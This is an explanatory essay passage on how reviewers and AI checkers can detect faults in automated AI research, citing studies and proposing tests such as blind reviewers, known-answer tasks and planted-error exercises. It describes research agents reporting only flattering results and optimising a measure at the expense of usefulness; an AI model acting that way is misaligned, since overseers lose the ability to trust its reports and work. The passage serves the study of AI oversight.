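Reviewers can judge automated research much more accurately when they see the code and logs as well as the finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested an AI checker on three faults in such research, such as reporting only the most flattering results. With the paper alone, the checker was right 45–54% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the code and logs as well, it was right 70–80% of the time. This suggests a fairly easy precaution, which is to reject any result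 that an agent submits without its full records.

Most of these catches concern mistakes in carrying out a task. There is less evidence that AI reviewers notice when the task itself is the wrong one. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, the research agent never questioned the measure it was optimising, although the set-up did not allow it to change that measure. People had to point out when the agent was improving the number at the expense of usefulness. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually design such measures themselves. A flaw in a measure would then affect every study that relied on it.

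### Testing on results that are already known

Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could settle parts of this dispute before more is at stake. Most of them need tasks that are hard for the reviewer but have a known answer. These tasks can come from work that only specialists can check, as in the sandwiching experiments, or from research that people finished after the model's training data ends. In the second case, the agent can't have memorised the result, and reviewers who don't know it have to judge the agent's work on its merits.

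Kirgis and colleagues came close to the second design, since nobody outside the original teams had seen the findings. But their reviewers had inside knowledge of the questions. To measure a blind spot, researchers would need to add a second group of reviewers without that knowledge and count how many wrong conclusions this group accepted. They could compare the counts for agents before and after training on approval, or for agents and human researchers.

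Such a study would need about 100 wrong papers in each group to distinguish reliably between reviewers who accept 40% of wrong conclusions and reviewers who accept 60%. At $3,000 per paper, it would cost about $600,000 before paying reviewers. Smaller tasks would cost less but would be less like the research in question.

Other proposals concern how to combine evidence. Researchers could test whether agents make good forecasts about sets of events that depend on one another, since anyone who treats related events as independent will be badly overconfident. Alternatively, one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. This would show which kinds of error each kind of review misses, although errors planted on purpose may differ from those that training produces.

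Researchers could also give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from a finished project, up to some midway point, and compare its next steps with the human team's. Older models could be tested on more projects because their training data ends earlier, but they are less capable than the agents people worry about. Questions that researchers have answered within a year or two are mostly ones that an experiment could answer, so these tests would be least informative about judgements that no experiment can settle.
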